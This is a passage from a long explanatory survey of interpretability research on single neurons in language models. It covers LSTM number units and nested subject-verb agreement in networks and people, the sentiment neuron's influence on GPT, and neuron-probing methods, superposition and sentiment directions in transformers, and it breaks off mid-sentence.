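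Removing unit 776 lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences by nearly 19 points, so Lakretz et al. understate its importance when they describe the contribution of units 776 and 988 to overall performance as limited. Their description is accurate for short sentences, and for 988 on the Wikipedia sentences.

### One network and its replications

All the figures for units 776, 988 and 1150 come from one trained network. Lakretz and colleagues say in a footnote that their key findings also held for networks with other random starting weights and other settings, but give no numbers and do not say which findings these were.

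Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) ran a more informative follow-up on Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They examined the Italian network of Gulordava and colleagues and 19 more that they trained in the same way from different random weights. They removed the most important units one after another and tested each network on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Accuracy fell to chance after two removals on average, and after fewer than four in every network. In 19 of the 20 networks, the gates of the most important unit followed the same pattern as in English, with the input gate opening at the subject and the forget gate staying high until the verb.

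In seven networks, a single unit stored both singular and plural, taking a negative value for one and a positive value for the other, so separate singular and plural units are only one possible outcome. The Italian networks did better with singular subjects than plural ones, the opposite of the English result, and fell below chance once they had lost enough number units. Both findings are consistent with a singular default.

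The same 20 networks developed similar units for grammatical gender, which Italian adjectives share with the noun they describe. Removing three units brought gender agreement close to chance on average. Gender was much harder to control in Bau and colleagues' translation model, but the tasks are too different to compare directly, because removing the stored gender here only has to disrupt a choice between two adjective endings.

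These replications make it very likely that LSTMs of this design, trained on Wikipedia, learn to carry number over long distances in a few units. They do not show the same for the syntax unit, which the researchers did not look for in Italian because they lacked suitable data. The researchers argued that similar units must exist because the number units behaved correctly. Something must control the number units' gates, but it could be a group of units with modest weights instead of one with very large weights. The detailed evidence for a single readable controller still comes from the English network.

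The replications also do not show what other architectures would learn. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that 18 neurons and one attention head captured most of the agreement signal in a transformer with about a billion weights, so small agreement mechanisms are not unique to LSTMs.

If the few units that store grammatical number can hold only one value at a time, the network should make more errors when one long-distance agreement lies inside another, as in "the boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues later tested this prediction on the Italian network and on native speakers.

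## Predictions from the number neurons, tested on nested sentences and on people, 2020 to 2022

When one long-distance agreement lies inside another, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues predicted, an LSTM with only a few number units should get the inner verb wrong. In the following sentence, bold marks the outer subject and its verb, and italics mark the inner pair:

The **boys** that the *farmer* near the fathers *watches* **know** the daughters.

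The number units store the plural of "boys" and hold it until "know". That leaves only the short-range units to store the number of "farmer", and they switch to plural at "fathers". The network should therefore get "know" right but predict "watch" instead of "watches", even though "watches" is much closer to its subject than "know" is. If the sentence began with "The boy", the stored number would suit both verbs, so the test needs two subjects that differ in number.

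The failure should also depend on two features of the sentence. If the first verb comes before the second subject, the number units can reset between the two. If the inner verb directly follows its subject, as in "the farmer watches", the short-range units can supply the number.

### The number units in Italian

The researchers tested the prediction in Italian, partly because the Italian network of Gulordava and colleagues handled nested sentences better than the English one. Unit 815 was the most important number unit in the Italian network, and its value is negative for a singular subject and positive for a plural one.

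Removing unit 815 lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% on sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor. Removing a single unit had lowered accuracy to near chance in English, but it did not do so in any of the 20 Italian networks. After enough units were removed, the networks predicted a singular verb for a plural subject about 90% of the time. In the network with unit 815, ten other units tracked the most recent noun, as in English.

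The prediction depends on what the units store as well as on how few there are. A few units could in principle store the numbers of two subjects, one each. But the second most important unit also stored the outer subject's number, though less reliably, and the third showed no clear long-range memory.

### Where the network failed

Lakretz and colleagues gave the network 4,096 sentences of each of four types. This table shows how well it did on the second subject's verb, in italics, when the two subjects differed in number:

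| Sentence type | Example, translated | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The **son says** that the *boy loves* | Good | Almost no errors |
| Successive, long | The **son says** that the *friend* next to the boy *knows* | Good | Almost no errors |
| Nested, short | The **son** that the *boy observes* **avoids** | None | Many errors, but better than chance |
| Nested, long | The **son** that the *girl* next to the fathers *loves* **avoids** | Poor | Worse than chance |

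The network did better than chance on the outer verb of both nested types, as predicted. The activity of unit 815 also fitted the explanation. In successive sentences, its activity returned to about zero after the first verb, and the unit then stored the second subject's number. In nested sentences, the unit held the outer subject's number throughout the inner clause.

Comparing the sentence types rules out simpler explanations. The network had almost no trouble with the long successive sentences, which have the same kind of distracting noun before the verb, and it stayed above chance on the short nested sentences, which have the same kind of outer subject. It fell below chance only when a sentence had both.

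If the network had only lost the inner subject's number, it would have chosen the right verb form about half the time. It did worse, so something was biasing it towards the wrong form. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network usually matched the inner verb to the outer subject, whose number was still stored in unit 815.

### Sixty-one readers

The researchers then asked whether people make the same mistakes. Sixty-one psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native Italian speakers, each read 540 sentences over two sessions of about 45 minutes. The words appeared one at a time, two per second, and the students pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, another third had one verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers. The researchers counted how often the students missed a wrong verb.

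People and the network both made few errors on successive sentences. On nested sentences, both made more errors when the two subjects differed in number, and the increase was larger for the inner verb than for the outer one. This result is surprising if distance alone makes agreement hard, because the outer verb is always farther from its subject.

Lengthening the inner clause of the nested sentences made the network much worse, while people's errors increased somewhat but not significantly. On the long nested sentences, the network fell below chance on the inner verb, and people stayed above it, though only marginally (p = 0.028).

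The experiment found no effect of length, but this is weak evidence that length doesn't affect people. The 180 sentences with a wrong verb covered 36 combinations of sentence type, tested verb, and singular or plural nouns. If the researchers divided the sentences evenly, each student saw only five per combination, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The network chooses between two verb forms, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For people, the chance level depends on how readily they report a mistake. A reader who reported mistakes at random in a third of sentences, for example, would miss two-thirds of the wrong verbs.

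Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, in that the network can manage one long-distance agreement at a time and people can manage two. They don't think the network had too little text to learn from. It trained on about 80 million words, while they estimate that children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years, and long nested sentences are rare in both.

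The similarities do not show that people use anything like number units, because other theories also predict trouble with inner verbs. Lewis and Vasishth's 2005 model of human memory, for example, predicts that readers will take longer over the inner verb than the outer one, although it makes no direct prediction about agreement errors. LSTMs also match people only some of the time. In *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All Agreement Attraction Effects*, the networks reproduced the main result in three of six simulations of earlier experiments on human agreement errors.

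In *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) predicted from the network that long-range number storage in the brain should occupy small, specialised regions, and that some syntactic regions should stay active from the subject to the verb. They warned against reading this as a "grandmother cell" theory, since one unit in the network could correspond to many neurons in the brain.

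### Training on nested sentences

The Italian network was trained on Wikipedia text that contained few long nested sentences. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on more such sentences would help. They generated artificial sentences in which made-up nouns and verbs agreed in number, with up to five pairs nested inside one another. They could vary the depth of nesting separately from the number of filler words between nouns and verbs.

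The study trained six kinds of recurrent network, including plain networks, LSTMs and two designs with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A stack suits nesting because the most recent subject gets its verb first. All six kinds could handle longer gaps between subject and verb than they had seen in training, but none learned a rule that worked reliably at greater depths of nesting.

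The LSTMs did best on the innermost and outermost verbs and worst on those in the middle. People have a similar weakness. English speakers often accept "The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack", although the middle verb is missing. This pattern also has a competing explanation, dependency locality theory, which gives each verb a difficulty score based on how many nouns and verbs separate it from the words it connects to. In "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", the three verbs score 3, 7 and 5, so the theory also predicts the most trouble in the middle.

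The most important result for the number units came from unit 23 of one LSTM. In sentences with three nested pairs, this unit held the numbers of all three subjects at once, with the older ones as smaller differences in its value. A simple formula shows how this is possible:

c = n₃ + n₂/2 + n₁/4

- c is the value of the unit.
- n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of the outer, middle and inner subjects, each 1 for plural and -1 for singular.

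The sign of c always matches n₃, because the other two terms can add up to at most 0.75. After the inner verb, the network can subtract n₃, and the sign of what remains gives n₂. After the middle verb, it can do the same to recover n₁. The real unit need not follow this formula exactly, but the formula suggests that the oldest number is the easiest to lose, because it has the smallest effect on c. With 12 filler words instead of two between nouns and verbs, unit 23 no longer kept the outer subject's number clearly, even in sentences with only two pairs.

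A single unit can therefore hold more than one number, which weakens the original argument that a network with few number units can hold only one number at a time. The Italian network's limit seems to come from how it learned to use its number units on text with little deep nesting, not from a fixed limit on what a unit can store.

### Transformers on the same sentences

Transformers have no memory cell that an outer subject could fill. Their attention mechanism can directly access any earlier word, so they might be expected to handle the inner verb well. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested six English transformers (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa) and two Italian ones.

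On short nested sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", the English transformers made almost no errors on the inner verb. Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", sharply reduced their accuracy. All four GPT-2 models fell below chance on the inner verb when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The RoBERTa models did so in the opposite case as well. The Italian transformers did badly even on short nested sentences, probably because they had too little training, so their results add little.

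The researchers also tested the English LSTM in which number units 776 and 988 were first found. The model performed below chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, as the original account predicts. But on short nested sentences, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, at rates above 20%. The account predicts good performance there, because the number units should have preserved the outer subject's number.

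The evidence for the number-unit account is therefore mixed. The account correctly predicted an unusual failure in LSTMs, including which verb would be wrong and what would make it worse. Few interpretations of single neurons have passed a test like that. But transformers fail on the same verb without any LSTM cells, so the failure alone is not good evidence of the mechanism. Both kinds of model may do badly because such sentences are rare in their training text. In the below-chance cases, the most recent noun also has the wrong number, so short-range cues could contribute too. If the account is right, setting unit 815 to the inner subject's number just before the inner verb should remove most of the errors. Lakretz and colleagues did not report such a test, which would help separate these explanations.

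The comparison between transformers and people is also uneven. The Italian students had 40 practice sentences and feedback after every answer, while the models saw each sentence without any examples. GPT-2 is much weaker than later models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six more recent models with comprehension questions on 360 nested sentences. As nesting deepened, the models became less accurate and relied more on which events were plausible. Models trained to reason step by step did better but still made such mistakes. These questions test understanding of who did what to whom, so they don't show whether the models would choose the right verb form.

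### Agreement neurons in transformers

Other researchers looked for an equivalent of the number units in transformers. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, measured how individual neurons affected the choice of verb. They found that the models used two mechanisms for different sentence structures. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended this to several languages. They found that models used one set of neurons when the verb directly followed its subject and another when words came between them, which resembles the LSTM's division between short-range and long-range units. In multilingual models that predict the next word, many of these neurons handled agreement in several languages.

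*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) traced much of one layer's effect on the verb in a Gemma model from Google to neuron 2069. Its activation is negative after a singular subject and positive after a plural one, much like that of unit 815, but it does not store the number over time. Instead, one attention head copies the subject's number, encoded as a single direction, to the position before the verb, where neuron 2069 and others read it.

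A transformer can depend heavily on that copying step. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), blocking one attention link between subject and verb reduced accuracy to about chance in three of four tiny transformers trained on agreement. The fourth sent some of the information through another layer.

The mechanism can also change while the behaviour stays much the same. Yao and colleagues followed the transformer with the 18-neuron agreement circuit through training. At first it chose the singular verb whatever the subject. It was right on 99.0% of test pairs by step 2,000 of 143,000 and on 94.8% at the end. Accounting for at least half of the effect took 42 neurons at the subject at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Two attention heads carried the subject's grammatical number early in training, and a different head carried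 it later. A description of the circuit at one point in training could therefore be wrong about the same model at another.

In the most recent study, Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to look for directions instead of neurons. In a transformer with 70 million weights, they found separate features for plural nouns, for plural main subjects and for producing plural verbs. Removing the plural features from a plural subject made the model choose a singular verb, and two larger models gave similar results. The singular features had a weaker effect, so Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats unmarked nouns as singular. This might explain why GPT-2 had the most trouble with a singular subject between two plural nouns, since an unmarked subject would have little to counteract the plural marks around it. Some of the features that the small model used for plural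 nouns had no effect on the verb, so finding a plural feature did not show that the model used it for agreement.

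## What researchers came to expect of single neurons, 2017 to 2022

The early single-neuron results, above all the sentiment neuron, led researchers to expect that a large enough network might learn high-level concepts just by predicting text, without labels. This expectation helped lead OpenAI to its GPT models. The results also led researchers to expect that they might understand and control a network by finding the right neurons. That expectation prompted new tools and methods, as well as warnings that a few striking neurons are weak evidence about a whole network.

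### OpenAI's conclusions in 2017

In its April 2017 announcement, OpenAI described its researchers as "very surprised" that predicting the next character had led to an interpretable feature. Their main conclusion was that training large models to predict the next step in large amounts of data "may be a good approach" to learning useful representations without labels. They suggested trying the same with video, where predicting the next frame might produce features for recognising objects, scenes and actions.

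Radford and colleagues called the underlying phenomena "more mysterious than clear" and wanted to check whether a broader collection of text would work as well. In the paper, they stressed how much the training text mattered. They thought it "unrealistic" to expect a model trained on a set of books where romance and fantasy were the most common genres to preserve the exact sentiment of a review.

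### From the sentiment neuron to GPT

A year later, OpenAI trained GPT-1, a 12-layer transformer, to predict the next word or word fragment in more than 7,000 unpublished books of much the same kind. The researchers then adjusted its weights on labelled examples of each task, a step called fine-tuning. The 2017 team had instead left its network unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to the activations.

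When OpenAI released GPT, it wrote, "We developed this approach following our sentiment neuron work". It said the earlier work had shown that unsupervised learning can produce surprisingly discriminative features when given enough data. This statement is the best evidence of influence because OpenAI made it at the release, years before ChatGPT made the origins of GPT a popular subject.

However, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues do not cite the 2017 study in the accompanying paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They name two methods as their closest predecessors, both of which trained an LSTM to predict text and then fine-tuned it to classify documents. Dai and Le published one of these in 2015, so the two-stage approach is older than the sentiment neuron. OpenAI's announcement also credits both methods.

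GPT-1's results supported the lesson about training, because learning to predict text raised scores more than replacing the LSTM with a transformer did. Averaged over eight tasks, the full model scored 74.7. An LSTM trained in the same two stages scored 69.1, and a transformer that skipped the first stage, learning to predict text, scored 59.9.

On sentiment, GPT-1 scored 91.3% on the Treebank after fine-tuning, below the 93.2% scored by a sparse version of the byte-level multiplicative LSTM, which Radford had helped develop. But GPT-1 did well on a wider range of tasks, setting records on nine of 12 datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense.

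The researchers also tried GPT-1 on the Treebank without fine-tuning. They added the word "very" to the end of each sentence and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. It was right about 80% of the time. The sentiment neuron alone had scored 88.52% on the same collection, though with a threshold fitted to labelled sentences. GPT-1, which was trained on novels, had evidently learned a good deal about sentiment, but probably less than a model trained on reviews, as the 2017 paper would suggest.

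This test also let researchers get an answer from the model's ordinary output without finding a neuron or knowing where the model stored sentiment.

### What OpenAI's researchers said later

Sutskever described the connection in an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He called the sentiment neuron work "the precursor to GPT-1", said that it "influenced our thinking a lot", and gave Radford much of the credit. In the Stanford CS25 talk *Transformers in Language*, a speaker from OpenAI called the same work "the first sign of life" in the company's efforts to learn from unlabelled text.

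Sutskever explained the idea behind the 2017 model in terms of compression. A model's score in bits per byte is roughly the number of bits a program needs to store each byte of text using the model's predictions. That model scored 1.12, so it could shrink similar reviews to about 14% of their original size, not counting the space for the model. He argued that compressing text this well requires a model to discover the hidden facts that shaped it, such as whether the reviewer was pleased.

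These accounts agree with the 2018 announcement, so the influence on OpenAI's thinking is well documented. It is less clear whether finding a single neuron mattered. The 2018 announcement refers only to useful features in general, and the case for pre-training would have been almost as strong if sentiment had been spread evenly over all 4,096 units. A single neuron probably made the result more memorable and persuasive, but none of these accounts includes that claim.

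Sutskever told Huang that OpenAI had believed in large models from the beginning, before it found the sentiment neuron, and that the open question was what to use scale for. The 2017 result suggested using it to predict text.

### Original claims and later retellings

Some later accounts make stronger claims than the original paper. Sutskever told Huang the team had discovered that predicting the next character well enough produces a sentiment neuron. Radford and colleagues had called it an open question why their model represented sentiment so clearly. Several teams later retrained the same design on the same kind of reviews and found such a neuron each time, so Sutskever's claim is reasonable for that design, but the evidence doesn't show that it holds for good predictors in general.

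Ilya Sutskever said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the sentiment neuron appeared when the team increased the LSTM from 500 cells to 4,000. He took this as "very clear evidence" that a small network does not capture sentiment while a large one does. He argued that a model learns spelling and syntax first, and starts learning meaning once it has little left to gain from them.

The 2017 paper does not report this comparison. It describes training smaller models but comparing them only on how well they predicted text. Denk's experiments support the general trend, since networks with more units were more likely to develop a sentiment neuron. But a small network without such a neuron could still spread information about sentiment over many units. To show that it had not captured sentiment, researchers would have needed to test a classifier that used all its units.

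At Stanford, someone asked whether a complicated architecture had encouraged the neuron to form. The speaker answered that the model was "just a pure LSTM". It was a multiplicative LSTM, but the difference may not matter much, since Denk's plain LSTM also developed a sentiment neuron. More importantly, the speaker didn't mention that any LSTM gives each unit its own gates, which Radford and colleagues had suggested might encourage local codes. The architecture may therefore have helped to produce a sentiment neuron, even though nobody designed the network to have one.

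Critics also simplified the findings. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, report that ablating the sentiment neuron had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment, but Donnelly and Roegiest had removed the neuron only from a classifier's inputs, not from the running network.

### Tools for finding neurons

The expectation about interpretability developed mostly outside OpenAI. When Lex Fridman asked how to make language models interpretable, Sutskever first suggested having them generate text. He also mentioned analysing neurons, but compared interpreting a model to learning what a person thinks by asking them questions.

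The researchers who had studied translation neurons were more committed to the approach. Their toolkit, NeuroX, let other people search for neurons instead of relying on chance discoveries. Belinkov and Glass, who had worked with its developers, describe it as a tool for finding and analysing individual neurons, mainly in translation models.

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues described the potential benefits of such searches. Developers might reduce bias or change a model's behaviour through the relevant neurons, make models smaller by removing neurons that contributed little, and design new architectures using knowledge of which neurons mattered. The survey distinguished "focused neurons", which learn a single concept, from "group neurons", which represent a concept together, and did not assume that each concept would have its own neuron.

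The survey by Sajjad and colleagues also shows that L1 regularisation had become a deliberate way to pick out a few specialised neurons. Radford and colleagues had used it only to classify text more accurately, and they found the sentiment neuron by chance.

Other methods work without a classifier. Mu and Andreas, whose 2020 method the survey describes, marked where a neuron was active and where a concept was present, then measured the overlap:

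overlap = (cases with both) / (cases with either or both)

If a neuron is active on 100 sentences, a concept occurs in 80, and 60 sentences have both, the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. The overlap is lower if the neuron responds to sentences without the concept or misses sentences with it. Like a probe's accuracy, the overlap measures only a correlation.

Sajjad and colleagues compared 12 kinds of method and marked only two as connecting a neuron to the model's predictions. One was ablation, as in the study of number units. Ablation becomes impractical when a concept depends on a group of neurons. One layer of the base version of BERT, a transformer that Google introduced in 2018, outputs 768 values for each word, each treated as a neuron. There are 294,528 possible pairs of these neurons and about 2 × 10²² sets of ten, so researchers have to use shortcuts that may miss the right set.

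The other method was attribution, which Dai and colleagues applied to facts in 2021. They hypothesised that transformers store facts in the neurons of their feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. To find these neurons, they used integrated gradients, a technique that raises activations gradually from a baseline to their actual values and attributes a share of the resulting change in the output to each neuron.

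Sajjad and colleagues call this a promising direction, but point out that a high score does not show what a neuron has learned. A neuron that makes "Paris" more likely after "The capital of France is" might represent that fact, but it might also respond to anything French or make city names in general more likely. Testing it on other sentences about France and other capitals would help distinguish these possibilities.

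### Which neurons get into papers

Papers usually show the neurons that make sense, which can make a network look easier to interpret than it is. One early method in the survey ranked the five-word contexts that activated each neuron most strongly, and a researcher then looked for a pattern in the top 20. If a researcher saw a pattern in 1% of neurons that had no consistent role, a layer of 4,096 such neurons would yield about 41 that seemed meaningful, which is more than enough examples for a paper.

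Testing the chosen neuron on new data protects against this kind of luck. If all 4,096 units in OpenAI's network had been useless, the best of them would probably have scored only about 51% on the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, so searching through many units does not explain the sentiment neuron's 92.30%. In the later version of their paper, Radford and colleagues took the further precaution of choosing their second network's best unit on separate validation data. They were concerned that training without labels might not produce useful features reliably.

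A neuron that scores well on a test isn't necessarily typical. Karpathy had found only about 5% of cells interpretable, and readers who saw just the best examples could easily have expected more. The passages used to illustrate a neuron may also be unrepresentative. Radford and colleagues disclosed that their six coloured reviews came from a high-contrast set, and Bau and colleagues disclosed that they had picked sentences on which their method worked. People can easily leave out these disclosures when they copy the pictures into a talk.

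Belinkov and Glass had raised a related concern in 2018, that researchers usually judged visualisations by a few examples and rarely asked other people to evaluate them. They concluded that it "remains to be seen" how useful visualisations would be.

### Hypotheses that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos made the most detailed case against relying on intuitive stories about single neurons. They argue that people who see a striking picture of a neuron may too readily assume that it represents everything the neuron does, then that the neuron handles a separate part of the task and that the rest of the network works similarly. They advise researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to be most sceptical of results that feel most intuitive.

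One of their examples shows how intuition can fail in many dimensions. For a single normally distributed number, values near the average are the most common. For 4,096 independent ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, almost every sample lies between 62 and 66 units from the average point, and practically none is near it. Images of random noise behave the same way. A program that searches for the ideal input to a noise-detecting neuron might produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that activate the neuron in practice.

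Leavitt and Morcos recommend hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They consider it weak to predict only that selective neurons exist, because a network might contain them without relying on them. A better hypothesis predicts that removing them will lower accuracy. Their strongest version also predicts where accuracy will fall. For example, removing curve-detecting neurons should lower accuracy more on images of round objects, and the drop should increase with the neurons' selectivity.

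The early language studies meet these standards to different degrees. Karpathy and colleagues showed only that interpretable cells existed. Radford and colleagues went further by fixing the sentiment neuron's value and checking whether the text changed, although Leavitt and Morcos cite that study only as an example of selectivity. Lakretz and colleagues came closest to meeting the strongest standard, since removing the plural unit harmed agreement with plural subjects but barely affected agreement with singular ones.

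Leavitt and Morcos also want researchers to compare single neurons with directions that combine several. If removing a direction does more damage, they would conclude that the network relies more on distributed codes. This comparison can favor directions, because there are infinitely many to choose from and only a limited number of neurons. Removing a direction that consists almost entirely of one neuron does about as much damage as removing that neuron, so a thorough search should always find a direction whose removal does at least nearly as much damage. A fair test would have to choose the neuron and the direction on one set of examples, compare them on another, and measure how much more damage removing the direction does.

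## Transformers: from neurons to directions, and the return to neurons, 2020 to 2026

Leavitt and Morcos had asked for comparisons between single neurons and directions. Transformers made the comparison hard to avoid, because their layers pass information through a vector whose individual coordinates need not mean anything. An LSTM's memory is different because its gates may encourage local codes, as Radford and colleagues had guessed. A calculation with two memory cells shows why they might.

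### Why gates favour single units

An LSTM's forget gate scales each memory cell separately. Suppose one cell holds a, the number of the subject, and another holds b, which records whether a quotation is open. When the quotation closes, the network should drop b and keep a. A forget gate of (1, 0) does this in one step:

(1, 0) ∘ (a, b) = (a, 0)

Now suppose the network stores the same two features rotated by 45 degrees. The two cells then hold:

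u = (a - b)/√2

v = (a + b)/√2

This loses no information, because a is still (u + v)/√2. But dropping b should leave a/√2 in both cells, and no fixed gate can do that. The gate on the first cell would have to equal a/(a - b), which depends on the values in memory. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, that is 2, but a gate can't exceed 1. Dropping b requires replacing each cell with the average of the two, and a gate can only scale its own cell.

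An LSTM could get around this by writing new content that cancels b, adding b/√2 to the first cell and subtracting it from the second. It would have to compute b from the previous hidden state, after the tanh and output gates have changed the values, and then write exactly the right amount. Storing each feature on its own axis is easier, but not the only possibility.

In *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) kept the LSTM's gates but made the new content depend only on the current input, so it could not cancel something already in memory. These networks did as well as full LSTMs in most of their tests. The gates therefore seem to account for much of an LSTM's performance, which makes it more plausible that they also shape how it stores features.

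*RotLSTM* (2021) describes an LSTM with an extra gate that performs the missing operation, rotating pairs of memory cells. On most tasks in a simple question-answering set, it needed fewer passes through the training data than an ordinary LSTM to reach similar or higher accuracy. The same gate did not help a GRU, a simpler gated network. Comparing the memory cells of the two LSTMs would be a good test of the argument that ordinary gates explain the readable units in LSTMs. If they do, features should fall on single cells less often in the network that can rotate its memory.

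The argument applies only to features that the network needs to keep for different lengths of time. If two features are always kept or dropped together, both gates have the same value, and a rotated pair works just as well. The argument also implies only that cells will not mix features. Many cells could still hold copies of the same feature, which is consistent with the many position neurons in Bau and colleagues' translation encoders.

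### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector for each word position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output back. The stream has no forget gate, and the weights that layers use to read from it and write to it can combine its coordinates in any way.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why its coordinates should therefore be arbitrary. Suppose R rotates the stream x, and every table that writes to the stream includes the same rotation. A table W that reads from it can undo the rotation:

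(W R⁻¹)(R x) = W x

Every layer then receives the same information as before, and the model makes the same predictions, but a feature that lay on a single coordinate may now be spread over all of them.

Elhage and colleagues tested this on a transformer with 200 million weights. They first simplified its normalisation step, which rescales the stream, so that it treated all directions alike. Random rotations then changed the model's prediction error much less than retraining from different starting weights did. They also trained models with random rotations between the layers and the stream, which learned about as well as ordinary models.

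In practice, the coordinates differed. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had extreme values, above 6 or below -6. Such values should rarely fall on particular coordinates if features point in random directions, and they disappeared when the researchers rotated the vectors.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the very large values on some coordinates to Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the effect disappeared in a model with 12 million weights trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Very large values don't show that a coordinate represents a human concept. But researchers also trained many LSTMs with Adam or similar methods, so the gates may not be the only reason for readable units in those networks.

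### More features than neurons

Transformers also have neurons that do act one by one. These are in the feed-forward layers, or MLPs:

n_j = σ(w_j · x + b_j)

added to the stream = n_1 o_1 + n_2 o_2 + ...

- n_j is the activation of neuron j.
- w_j is its list of input weights, and b_j is a constant.
- σ is a function applied to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
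- o_j is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream, scaled by its activation.

Rotation makes a difference here. ReLU turns (1, -1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, -1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, -1). This is some reason to expect a model's features to line up with its MLP neurons. The reason is different from the one for an LSTM, because an MLP neuron stores nothing from one word to the next.

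Researchers still disagree about how often networks do this. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes conflicting results but an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency towards local codes.

One reason for the conflict is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, along overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons store three features, A, B and C, along directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the next layer measures how far the activations point in its direction:

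| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| B | -0.5 | 0.87 | -0.5 | 1 | -0.5 |
| C | -0.5 | -0.87 | -0.5 | -0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |

When only one feature is active, the next layer can filter out the negative readings and identify it. When A and B are both active, interference reduces each to half strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. Neuron 1 changes with all three features, so a researcher who studied it alone would find it confusing.

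A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. The two rotated LSTM cells each respond to both features, but this isn't superposition because there are no more features than cells. Superposition, like rotation, would be awkward in an LSTM's memory, since two gates can't separately keep or clear three features.

### Concepts on single neurons

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for both kinds of neuron in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The researchers probed for more than 100 features, using 1 to 256 MLP neurons at a time.

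Some single neurons indicated the kind of text. One was active on French, another on code in the programming language Go, and a third on US patent documents. The Go neuron was active on the keyword "return" in Go but not in other programming languages with the same keyword. When the researchers fixed such a neuron at zero, the model became worse at predicting the matching kind of text, but its performance on other text barely changed.

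Removing one neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. A neuron can therefore be just as easy to interpret in a larger model even though the model depends on it much less. The larger model may have many other neurons that help with French.

The models encoded two-word phrases such as "social security" differently. The researchers probed for 21 of these phrases and found many neurons that almost perfectly separated a phrase from its words used apart. But on a wider sample of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those passages would have described the neuron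 wrongly.

Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the three had few other phrases in common. Only one two-word phrase can end at any given word, so these features never occur together, which makes them ideal for superposition.

On average, larger models used fewer neurons than smaller ones for programming languages and facts about people, but about as many for parts of speech. The researchers suggest that larger models can also split a concept into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

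Even the clearest neurons were hard to label. One detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of the words that activated it were in titles. The others were mostly in section headings, which were rare in the probe's random sample of other text. The French neuron also responded to French names in text in other languages.

### Sentiment as a direction

Since sentiment was the best-known concept on a single neuron, it makes a good test of what changed with transformers. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for it in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was perfect, I enjoyed it", and recorded the stream at the adjective. Their simplest method takes the difference between two averages:

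direction = average for positive adjectives - average for negative adjectives

They also tried four other methods, including k-means, which sorts the vectors into two groups without using labels. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, all five methods gave similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction scored below 0.03. The sentiment directions involved many coordinates of the stream, so someone checking one coordinate at a time would probably have missed them.

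The direction also reflected context. In "Don't doubt it", the value at "doubt" was negative in the early layers and became positive later, after the model had incorporated "Don't". With the k-means direction, the value changed sign in 96% of 27 similar examples.

To test whether the model used the direction, the researchers changed only that part of the stream:

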